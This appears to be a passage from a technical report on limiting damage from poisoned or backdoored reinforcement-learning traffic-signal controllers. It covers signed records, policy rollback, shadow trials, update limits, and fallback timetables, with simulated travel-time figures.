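An operator who can't rely on detection can still limit what a poisoned controller does. The advice below on signed records, saved policies, staged trials and update limits is engineering judgement, but simulations provide some relevant figures for fallback control.

Roadside equipment can attach a digital signature to each record so that the operator can detect edits made without the signing key. This protects data between collection and training, but it can't correct a reading that was false from the start, such as a count of 24 phantom vehicles, which the equipment would sign like any other. If the operator also records which data trained each policy, it can identify which policies to withdraw after discovering a compromised sensor. Signing the finished policy guards against someone replacing it before installation.

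Saved policies let the operator return to an earlier version, but that version must predate the tampering, not just its discovery. If an attack started six weeks ago and the city saves a policy every week, the last several versions are suspect. The operator also has to remove the false records from the replay buffer, or further training will repeat the damage. If the junctions average their networks, the operator has to restore them all together, because a single poisoned network would re-enter the average in the next round. Restoring an earlier version doesn't help if the original supplier implanted a backdoor, because every saved version would contain it.

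Before a new policy takes control, it can run beside the existing controller, receiving live readings and recommending phases while the existing controller operates the lights. Engineers can spot strange recommendations, though they can't observe how traffic would have responded. They could then run a live trial at a few junctions, alternating weeks of old and new control, as Zou and colleagues did in China. Such a trial could reveal general congestion but would probably miss a rare trigger.

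A conventional controller can also check every recommendation, as in the MDRC hardware test. Rules on permitted phases and minimum greens prevent dangerous signals, but a poisoned policy can follow them and still give a side street too little green time. A maximum red time of two minutes, for example, would limit how long drivers wait for a green light, whatever the policy has learned.

Limits on online updates are useful only if they apply to the total change. If each update may raise the probability of an action by at most 20% of its current value, ten updates can still raise it from 5% to 31%. The operator should compare the current policy with the last one that engineers approved, and pause learning when the difference becomes too large. Pausing also slows adaptation to genuine changes such as roadworks.

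The right fallback depends on what the attacker compromised. If the policy is poisoned but the sensors are sound, actuated control can still respond to demand. If the sensors are compromised, it can fail too, as the forged vehicles in the Montréal simulation showed, and a fixed timetable is safer. Li and colleagues ran fixed timetables as a baseline, which allows a comparison. These are average travel times in seconds with half the sensors missing:

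| Traffic data | Fixed timetable | Max-pressure, no recovery | Max-pressure with MDRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan 1 | 428 | 1,060 | 432 |
| Jinan 2 | 369 | 1,210 | 912 |
| Jinan 3 | 383 | 1,110 | 371 |
| Hangzhou 1 | 496 | 1,187 | 440 |
| Hangzhou 2 | 407 | 783 | 350 |

Two learned controllers were also tested on the same data. Without recovery, the fixed timetable was faster in all 15 comparisons. With MDRC, the timetable was still faster in six. However, the timetable ran from the start of each test, whereas a city that switched to it during an attack would first have to clear the queues that had formed.

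Falling back too readily can also lengthen delays. In Kwesiga and colleagues' main test, the learned controller had shorter delays than the actuated control it would have switched to. An attacker who could set off false alarms could force that switch at will, while one who controlled the reported rewards could hide the decline that should prompt it. The alarm should therefore rely on independent measurements, such as the vehicle travel times suggested earlier.
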